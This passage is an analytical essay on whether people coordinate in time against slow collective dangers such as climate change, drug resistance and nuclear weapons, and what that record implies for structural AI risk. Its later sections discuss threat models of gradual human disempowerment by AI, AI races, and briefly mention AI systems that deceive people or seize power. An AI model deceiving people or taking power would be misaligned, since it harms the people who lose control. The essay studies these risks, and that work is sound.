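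The other conditions mattered a great deal. In the smaller collection, the chance that countries would substantially improve their behaviour was 95% when they understood the problem fairly well, their interests did not clash badly, and they had strong institutions and leadership. When all three conditions were reversed, the chance was 11%. These figures overstate how often the treaties succeeded, because better behaviour doesn't always solve the problem. The experts also knew how each treaty had turned out when they rated it, so they may have remembered the failures as harder problems than they seemed at the time.

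We can't separate the effects of these conditions using the four cases alone. If six of them could each be favourable or unfavourable, they would form 64 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four. Nearly all the conditions were favourable in the ozone case, so we can't tell which of them were necessary.

Young finds that a treaty's design often affects the result more than how hard the problem was. Generally friendly countries have done badly at conserving Atlantic tuna, while rivals agreed on a successful treaty for Antarctica at the height of the Cold War. Governments might therefore have done better on the climate with better treaties, although Young thinks some of the ozone treaty's most notable features would not work for the climate.

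### Three different problems

The three failures differ in kind, though writers often call them all collective-action failures. A stable climate is a public good that countries provide too little of. Antibiotic effectiveness is a commons that doctors and farmers overuse. Nuclear disarmament involves rivals who disagree about whether the proposed remedy would make them safer.

The line between a public good and a commons is not sharp. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* treats the climate as a commons too. This is reasonable because the air can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before warming passes a given limit, and each country's emissions leave less room for the others. *A Pandemic Instrument Can Start Turning Collective Problems into Collective Solutions* warns that describing antimicrobial resistance only as a commons leaves out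 other parts of the problem. For example, developing a new antibiotic is closer to providing a public good, while getting existing antibiotics to poor patients is a problem of access.

These differences call for different remedies. Countries that provide too little of a public good need a way to share the cost, while users of a commons need limits on use. Rivals who disagree about whether they want a remedy need to settle that before inspections or penalties can help them achieve it.

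The Montreal Protocol's methods therefore don't transfer easily to drug resistance. Its members stopped selling CFCs to countries that refused to join. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) argues that it would be unethical to do the same with human antibiotics, though trade limits might help to reduce overuse on farms. Containing resistance would also cost far more, an estimated $4–9 billion a year, whereas the ozone treaty's fund received $965 million for its last three-year budget. By the end of 2022, donors had committed about $27 million to the main UN fund on resistance, less than 1% of the estimated cost for one year.

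Even complete cooperation would not end antimicrobial resistance. Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared it with climate change and tobacco in *Global action on antimicrobial resistance*. They judged that the other two could have lasting solutions, but that action on resistance can only ease the problem, because microbes will always adapt.

### Were the failures chosen because they failed?

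A defender of the mobilization claim can object that critics found failures because they searched for them. Choosing cases by their outcome can change a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time she reached different conclusions from the original study.

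To see how much the objection weakens the evidence, imagine two worlds, one where people solve 30% of slow dangers in time and one where they solve 70%. Suppose we draw three dangers at random and find that people failed to solve any of them in time. The chance of this is 0.7³, or 0.343, in the 30% world and 0.3³, or 0.027, in the 70% world, so it is 12.7 times as likely in the 30% world. Someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should now be 93% confident of living in the 30% one.

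Now suppose a critic looks through ten dangers and reports three failures. The critic can do this whenever at least three of the ten failed, which has a probability of 0.998 in the 30% world and 0.617 in the 70% world. The evidence therefore favours the 30% world by only 1.6 to 1, and someone who gave that world a 50% chance should raise it only to 62%. With twenty dangers to search, the critic would find three failures 96% of the time even in the 70% world, so reporting them would be almost no evidence for either world.

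The real selection was probably between these extremes. Climate change and nuclear war would be on almost any list of the greatest global dangers, whatever governments had done about them. But a danger stays on such lists partly because nobody has solved it. Ozone depletion, for example, would have been on many lists in 1987 but on few today.

The result also depends on how one counts the four cases. The table gives the odds if someone had drawn them at random.

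| How the cases are counted | Odds in favour of the 30% world |
|---|---|
| Three failures, ozone left out | 12.7 to 1 |
| Three failures and one success | 5.4 to 1 |
| Nuclear disarmament left out, ozone included | 2.3 to 1 |
| Nuclear deterrence counted as a success | 1 to 1 |

A person who thinks nuclear weapons keep the peace can therefore count two successes and two failures in the same four cases, which favour neither world. These odds also depend on the cases being independent, but many of the same governments handled all four, so a single weakness in them could explain several failures.

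Selecting the cases at random would not have solved the problem of having so few, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) point out in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. Even if 70% of slow collective-action problems were solved, three cases drawn at random would include at least two failures 22% of the time.

Larger collections are a better guide than the four cases, and they suggest a mixed record. Young reports that in the collection of 37 cases, half of the treaties changed how countries behaved and 35% played a significant part in solving the problem. That is closer to the 30% world, but the comparison is rough because the collection leaves out dangers that people handled without a treaty and dangers on which governments never agreed to one. Counting the first group would raise the success rate, and counting the second would lower it. The collection still shows that the four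 cases leave out a large middle group. Young puts climate near the bottom of the range and ozone near the top, with treaties on ship pollution and the endangered species trade in between.

### Lists of successes have the same weakness

Adams chose his examples too. If he had drawn four dangers at random and people had solved them all, the result would favour the 70% world by about 30 to 1, but only by less than 3 to 1 if he had picked four successes from ten dangers. Both figures assume that all four were successes, which readers disputed.

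Memory distorts such lists in two opposite ways. People forget disasters that somebody prevented, because nothing happened to remind them, and this makes the record look worse than it was. They also credit foresight for false alarms and lucky escapes, which makes the record look better. Suppose that of ten feared disasters that never happened, four were prevented, three were avoided by luck and three were false alarms. Someone who credits foresight for all ten counts six successes too many, while someone who remembers only one of the four real successes counts three too few. An accurate count would have to start from the warnings people gave before anyone knew the results.

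### What counts as "in time"

Even a complete list of warnings would not settle the matter unless people agreed on what counts as success. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on selection bias in case studies, notes that researchers arguing about such bias sometimes get stuck on how to define the outcome and what to compare it with. Readers who argued over whether smoking and the slave trade refute Adams's law had the same problem.

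The law's critic would not call a problem fixed while it was still getting worse. Deaths from smoking were already falling in rich countries by 2000, so the critic thought they should have peaked worldwide by then at the latest. The law's defender replied that smoking in rich countries and smoking in poor ones could count as separate disasters. Pitchforth and colleagues, who were judging policy rather than counting deaths, treat tobacco control as a relative success, partly because governments adopted a binding treaty on it in 2003.

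The defender pointed out that British campaigners against the slave trade founded their society in 1787 and won abolition of the trade in the British Empire twenty years later, which is fast for a change of that size. The critic answered that any delay in stopping a deliberate harm was too long, and that people who cause a harm have not averted a disaster just because they act early enough to limit the damage.

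The same disagreement arises over the four main cases.

| Standard | Climate change | Antimicrobial resistance | Nuclear disarmament | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm since the stakes were known | No | No | Yes, so far | No |
| Danger no longer growing | No | Death rate down since 1990, resistance up | No, since usable warheads are increasing again | Yes |
| Governments met their own goal | No | No | No | Yes |

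Exactly one case clearly succeeds by each standard, but it is not always the same case. By the strictest standard it is nuclear weapons, though perhaps only by luck. The ozone case fails that standard because the Antarctic hole had already formed when governments signed the treaty.

A judgement can also change with time. Young's examples are a treaty on North Pacific fur seals, which worked for a while and later collapsed, and Europe's agreement on air pollution, which started slowly and became more effective. Declines are especially hard to foresee. Breitmeier and colleagues' model of how treaties change from one period to the next predicted many of the improvements but none of the declines. By 2010, nuclear arsenals had seen 25 years of steep cuts, and an observer could easily have expected the cuts to continue.

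### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that people always act in time is false, because climate change is a clear counterexample by governments' own standard. One counterexample is enough, however it was found, so the objection about selection does not apply here. Saying that people may yet fix climate change does not save the claim, because without a deadline no delay could ever count as evidence against it.

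The four cases can't show whether people *usually* act in time. The larger collections give some reason to doubt that they do, but they cover only problems that have treaties.

Knowledge of a problem is not always enough, even when the world as a whole can afford the remedy. Governments have left many inexpensive emissions cuts unmade. The claim that knowledge is enough when a remedy is affordable would hold if "affordable" meant worthwhile for each party acting alone, but it would then be nearly trivial.

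The evidence best fits a narrower version of the claim, that people who understand a slow danger tend to act against it when they agree on a cheap remedy and when those who must change either gain from changing or get help with the cost. The ozone treaty met these conditions, and the Danish and Dutch cuts in farm antibiotics largely did too. Under this version, governments could still create the conditions themselves, for example by paying poorer countries to join a treaty or by making a substitute cheaper.

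The cases are also consistent with latent collective control, the idea that countries could control a danger if they acted together. The ozone treaty is an example of countries doing so. The three failures do not show that cooperation on those dangers is impossible, because the countries that mattered most never made a full joint attempt.

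## What the record implies for structural AI risk

Structural AI risk lacks the conditions that helped people act on the ozone layer and on farm antibiotics. Experts disagree about how serious it is, there is no agreed remedy, and the companies that would have to hold back expect to profit from going ahead. The harm might also weaken people's ability to respond to it, which is not true of climate change or drug resistance. But much of the harm would fall within the countries that allow it, so each government has more reason to act alone than it does on climate change. The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that people will coordinate in time, but not enough to be sure they won't.

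### The argument for pessimism

The pessimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have done too little about slow dangers when those who caused the harm gained at once, the harm fell later and on many people, nobody was clearly to blame, and states feared falling behind their rivals.
2. Structural AI risk has all of these features.
3. Scientists agreed on the basic facts of climate change before most of the negotiations, but experts do not agree about structural AI risk.
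4. Structural harm from AI would weaken people's ability to respond to it.
5. Therefore, people are less likely to coordinate against structural AI risk than against climate change.

The first premise rests on three cases that critics may have chosen because they were failures. None of the three fits the premise perfectly. The main producers of fossil fuels are easy to identify, for example, and a nuclear war would do much of its harm within days.

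The second premise is stronger. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money this year, while the effects of thousands of companies doing the same would appear slowly in wages, taxes and elections. It would also be hard to say who caused them. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar difficulty, although its authors, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that AI will cause a sudden catastrophe. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually trace the fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Structural AI risk is more like the harm from social media's recommendation algorithms. Researchers still dispute how much harm these algorithms have done, regulators have been slow to act, and competition from TikTok has pushed other companies to rely on them more.

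On the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last because the two camps' worldviews differ so much that new evidence is unlikely to settle it. This matters because Breitmeier and his colleagues found that a good understanding of the problem is close to necessary for a successful treaty. Governments acted on the ozone layer before they were certain of the cause, but they had a chemical mechanism and a projection of how much ozone would be lost. Nobody has an equivalent projection for the loss of human influence, or knows at what point it would become irreversible. In laboratory experiments, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

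### Five conditions for a tragedy

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) tries to turn this kind of pessimism into a theorem. He argues that a group will fail to coordinate if and only if five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions separately to the race to build advanced AI and the gradual replacement of people, because they are different problems.

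| Condition | Developers racing to build advanced AI | Employers replacing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent actors | Yes, though only a few lead | Yes, millions |
| One actor's advantage harms others | Yes | Yes |
| Going ahead pays best whatever others do | Depends on the danger to the developer | Usually |
| Every actor would prefer that all held back | Only if they take the danger seriously | Doubtful, since owners may gain |
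| Nobody can enforce an agreement | Largely true between countries | False within a country |

The theorem adds little, because failure follows almost by definition from its conditions. The first four describe the problem of the ten households and their levee, and the fifth is that no institution can solve it. The main question is whether these conditions hold.

Dasdan is too quick to conclude that his conditions hold. He counts bank runs as an example, but a depositor who is sure that nobody else will withdraw has no reason to withdraw either. Bank runs therefore fail his third condition and are assurance games. The ozone case, which he does not list, shows that a condition can hold for some countries, such as India and China before they received aid, but not for others, such as the United States.

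The fourth condition is the weakest for structural risk. Dasdan gives three reasons why even a company that expects to win the AI race should prefer that everyone hold back: uncontrolled AI could kill the winner too, nobody knows who will win, and rivals may soon catch up. The first reason concerns a catastrophe from a powerful system, not a slow loss of jobs and influence. If AI remains under control, its owners could gain for decades while other people lose. The owners would then prefer the race to an agreement, and the problem would be a distributive conflict.

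His third reason also undermines his claim that the pressure to race is extreme. That claim assumes falling behind would be permanent, but it would not be if rivals could catch up. According to an article in Lawfare, a lead would probably be temporary, since weapons have usually spread to other countries with the means to build them and digital technology is easier to copy.

Dasdan also calculates a "Tragedy Index". He rates each of the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. Advanced AI scores 3,981, while climate change and nuclear rivalry each score 1,000. His abstract describes the difficulty of governing AI as "orders-of-magnitude" greater, but AI's score is only about four times higher. Changing one rating by one level changes the score by a factor of 1.6, so three such changes account for the gap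 between AI and climate change. The index is only as reliable as the ratings, which are one author's judgement.

Dasdan's discussion of working hours is closer to structural AI risk. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that technological progress might bring a 15-hour week, or 780 hours a year. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, yet people typically work 1,350 to 2,200 hours a year or more. Dasdan blames competition, because a firm that cuts hours as its productivity rises loses sales to firms that don't.

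But his figures also show a large success. Annual working hours in industrialized countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, and Germans now work about 1,350. Between the 1890s and the 1940s, the reductions came mainly from labour movements and legislation. So people did restrain competition, partly by threatening to stop work, but that threat loses its force if employers no longer need them.

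### How the harm could weaken the response

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions also depend on people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern economy without it. If AI removed that dependence, the loss could feed on itself:

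1. Employers replace people with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors take business from those that refuse. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers but not for AI, which adds to the incentive. Students and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so there are fewer capable people to hire.
2. Workers earn a smaller share of national income. They have less money to influence what companies produce, and strikes do less damage.
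3. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less reason to keep workers satisfied.
4. Companies spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
5. The government relaxes the rules that protected workers, and employers replace more of them.

A hypothetical country shows how the third step might work. At first, its output is $100 billion, and 60% of that goes to wages, roughly the share in the United States for the past century. AI then doubles output to $200 billion but halves total wages to $30 billion.

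| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 170 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits, at 20% | 8 | 34 |
| Total tax | 26 | 43 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 21% |

The government has become richer while the country's workers have become poorer. A collapse in wages would once have cost the government more than two-thirds of its revenue, but would now cost it about a fifth. Workers have lost $21 billion after tax, and the government could easily afford to replace all of it by spending its extra $17 billion and raising the tax on profits from 20% to a little over 22%. Whether it would do so depends on how much influence the workers still have.

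Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or government payments while they lose their say over what the economy does. Economic growth could hide this loss, so people might see no reason to mobilize. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because suppliers stop producing what people can no longer afford.

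The older slow dangers left people's political power largely intact. A country can still pass a carbon tax as it gets hotter, and patients with drug-resistant infections can still vote. Climate change has something like the fourth step, because fossil fuel companies use their profits to lobby against regulation, but burning coal doesn't make governments less dependent on their citizens. Clean energy subsidies have even started a helpful loop by creating solar companies and workers who then defend the subsidies.

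A feedback loop can level off before people lose all their influence. Suppose AI first takes away 10% of the influence people have today, and each percentage point lost leads to the loss of another half a point through weaker rules and more lobbying. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20 points. If each point lost led to the loss of another 0.8, the total would be 50. At 0.9 or more, people would eventually lose all their influence. Nobody has measured how much further loss each point causes, so the loop could lead to anything from a moderate problem to a permanent one.

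Governments of oil-producing countries can also do without taxing people's work, so they offer an imperfect comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over longer periods, disputed that oil was the cause. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the third step if they exist before it begins. However, Norway's oil companies did not replace most of the country's workers.

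### Objections to the loop

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People don't want to lose control of their future, and capable, loyal AI advisers could tell them what was going to happen, suggest how to prevent it, and help them organize.

The older cases count against part of this objection. Governments have had competent advice on climate change since 1990, and it did not remove the incentive to leave the work to others. An AI adviser might truthfully warn a shop owner who wants Sundays off not to close alone. It would also obey a user who preferred not to hear about distant problems. But AI advisers might do more than the IPCC can by making agreements much easier to negotiate and check, which would help wherever people already want to cooperate.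 If the difficulty of negotiating and checking agreements is usually the main obstacle, Greenblatt is probably right. If the owners of AI have no wish to share their gains, loyal AI would only make them better at getting what they want.

Another objection is that power would pass to a small group of people rather than away from all people. A company whose AI works for its shareholders will pay them the profits, and it is hard to see why they would become unable to buy what they want. This is a plausible reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, but people who own no shares would still lose power. The remedy would also be different, because governments can tax rich shareholders, whereas nobody knows how to bargain with an economy that no human controls.

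Elections are a third obstacle to the loop. A politician could win votes by promising to tax AI profits and share them out, so the loop could finish only if elections stopped being fair or people were persuaded to vote against their own interests. The first four steps are therefore more credible than the permanent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But even a weak loop makes delay harmful, because workers can demand more while employers still need them. Hollywood writers did this in 2023, winning limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike.

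### The argument for optimism

In November 2023, Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* criticized the common assumption that society would ignore the dangers of AI until it was too late, which he called "inattentive humanity". He pointed to the year's public warnings, congressional hearings, the British AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, all of which came while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected this attention to continue because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over years, and nobody wants AI to kill them.

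Barnett also gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require developers to run sensible tests for deception on their most powerful models. The record since then is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI. Barnett worried more that governments would regulate hastily and badly. He cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they copied nothing illegally.

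His optimism was mostly about AI that deceives people or seizes power. He thought society might not address the long-term drift of AI systems' values without a special effort. He also had some sympathy for the argument that competition between AI systems works like evolution, favouring those that spread whether or not they serve people. These exceptions are the part of his subject closest to structural risk, and he did not expect society to solve that part by default.

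In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who feared a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider not building it. She said such restraint is less unusual than it sounds, since people have held back from other technologies, such as human cloning. She also questioned whether the race to build AI is a prisoner's dilemma, since winning is worth little if the machine kills the winner.

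A made-up example shows how the incentive to race depends on who would suffer in a catastrophe. Suppose the head of an AI company values survival at 100 and winning the race at another 20. If one company races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If both race, the chance is 30% and each is equally likely to win. The middle column shows what the head can expect on average, and the last column shows the same if the catastrophe would harm only other people.

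| | Catastrophe could kill the head too | Harm falls on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company races | 100 | 100 |
| Only this company races | 96 | 120 |
| Only the rival races | 80 | 100 |
| Both race | 77 | 110 |

In the middle column, each head does better by holding back, whatever the rival does. In the last column, each head does better by racing, and both prefer a race to an agreement that stops it. Leaders therefore have a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would harm them too, but no such reason to avoid a structural harm that leaves them rich.

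The first result depends on what the head believes. If the rival held back, racing would be the better choice for anyone who thought it added less than a 17% chance of disaster. Many researchers estimate the chance of disaster at less than 17%, but their estimates are usually for AI in general rather than for one company's decision to race.

The small number of companies involved is also a reason for hope. A few American and Chinese firms build the most advanced models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best AI chips. Governments could watch or restrict these firms much as they restricted the few dozen producers of CFCs. Dasdan warns that this control will weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and cites a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025.

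| Reason for optimism | Catastrophe from a single system | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few leading developers | Helps, since a few firms could agree to stop | Helps less, since millions of employers decide how to use AI |
| Concentrated chip supply | Helps while training needs the best chips | Helps somewhat, since using AI also takes chips |
| Change fast enough to notice | Helps if smaller accidents come first | Helps for jobs, but growth may hide a loss of influence |
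| Leaders at risk themselves | Helps if they believe it | Helps little if they own the AI |

Speed has a drawback for both kinds of risk, because it also leaves less time to pass laws.

### If AI spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, above all specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

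That would allow ordinary regulation to catch up. Competition led to dangerous practices in meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation until governments made companies bear the costs of poor safety. Among makers of self-driving cars, the more cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence and then closed. These are counterexamples to the idea that competition always defeats restraint. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they concede that regulation of social media has come too slowly.

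AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that advanced AI would spread slowly. AI quickly took over most of the coding at major AI companies, which is evidence against that claim. Software firms may be unusual, though, because they can adopt a new program more easily than a hospital can. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence of how quickly much better systems will spread.

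Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, the older cases show that having time to respond is not enough. Governments have had 34 years since the climate convention, about as long as electricity took to transform factories. The response to AI will still depend on who gains and who loses from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think structural harms such as inequality, job losses and the concentration of power will matter far more than catastrophe if AI turns out to be a normal technology, although they consider these harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Their main remedy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that resilience is important for diffuse risks too.

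But resilience requires many agencies and organizations to work together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's resilience efforts have been underwhelming, and call for better ordinary policymaking. Their plan therefore needs sustained cooperation, which governments have often failed to provide.

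### Where the analogies fail

The same essay explains why nuclear weapons are a poor model for controlling AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, while the basic techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Most of the value of AI also comes from peaceful uses, so a government gives up more by limiting AI than by limiting warheads. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that controlling AI like nuclear weapons would require ever stricter powers over research and software.

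For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Accidents at power stations did much of their harm nearby, so voters demanded protection, and countries did not race to build unsafe reactors. Structural harm is partly similar. If a government lets employers replace most of their workers with AI, its own citizens lose their wages and it faces their anger, so it has a reason to act whatever other countries do, as the United States had with CFCs.

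The reason is weaker than it looks, because rivalry between states still matters. A government that taxes AI heavily may see companies move abroad, and one that keeps slow human decision-makers in its army may fear defeat. National action on AI may resemble Europe's regulation of working hours. According to Dasdan, European countries have kept hours below American levels for decades, but this has required extensive regulation, and there has been constant pressure to relax it.

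Climate change is a misleading comparison in other ways. Governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they have no agreed measure of human influence. Climate mitigation has also become easier to afford because solar power is much cheaper than it was. With AI, the alternative to replacing people is to keep employing them, which becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper and better. A country that waits for this remedy to become affordable, as many did with the climate, could find that it costs more every year.

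Some lessons apply despite these differences. Knowing about a problem is not enough to get it solved, and since this comes from incentives rather than from chemistry or physics, there is little reason to expect AI to be an exception. The lesson about distributive conflict also applies, and may be a better guide than free-riding, because the main opponents of a remedy could be the owners of AI in each country. The claim that countries will wait for one another to act applies less well, because a government can capture much of the benefit of protecting its own workers.

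It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that structural AI risk will be harder to address than climate change. The lack of agreement about the problem and the rising cost of a remedy support this conclusion, while governments' domestic reasons to act count against it. The possible loss of people's political power could matter more than all of these, but it is the least certain factor.

### What the next few years could show

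Events could soon make one of these arguments look stronger. The table lists observations that would help to tell them apart.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Wages fall as a share of income, and governments tax AI profits to make up for it | People can respond while AI is replacing them |
| Wages fall as a share of income, and governments relax taxes and rules to keep AI companies | The loop has begun |
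| Experts from both camps agree on how to measure the loss of human influence | The disagreement is less permanent than Narayanan and Kapoor expect |
| Several rival countries adopt similar limits on replacing people | Competition between states is weaker than pessimists think |
| AI replaces few workers | AI spreads slowly, or people find new work |
| Governments pass stricter rules against AI hacking or bioweapons | They are acting on catastrophe, not on structural risk |

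The first two observations begin with the same fall in wages, so job losses alone would not settle the argument. Workers' share of income had declined in many countries before modern AI existed, according to studies that Dasdan cites, so researchers would have to separate AI's effect from that older trend. A tax or a limit would be more convincing if it survived a change of government, since voters have often reversed climate policies.

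If AI replaces few workers, that will be good news but weak evidence for the mobilization claim, because people will not have had to coordinate against anything. Labour disputes would be better evidence. Hollywood writers won limits on AI while studios still needed them. If workers keep winning such limits in industries where AI can already do most of the work, the loop is probably weak. If they win only where employers can't yet replace them, Kulveit and colleagues will have a stronger case.
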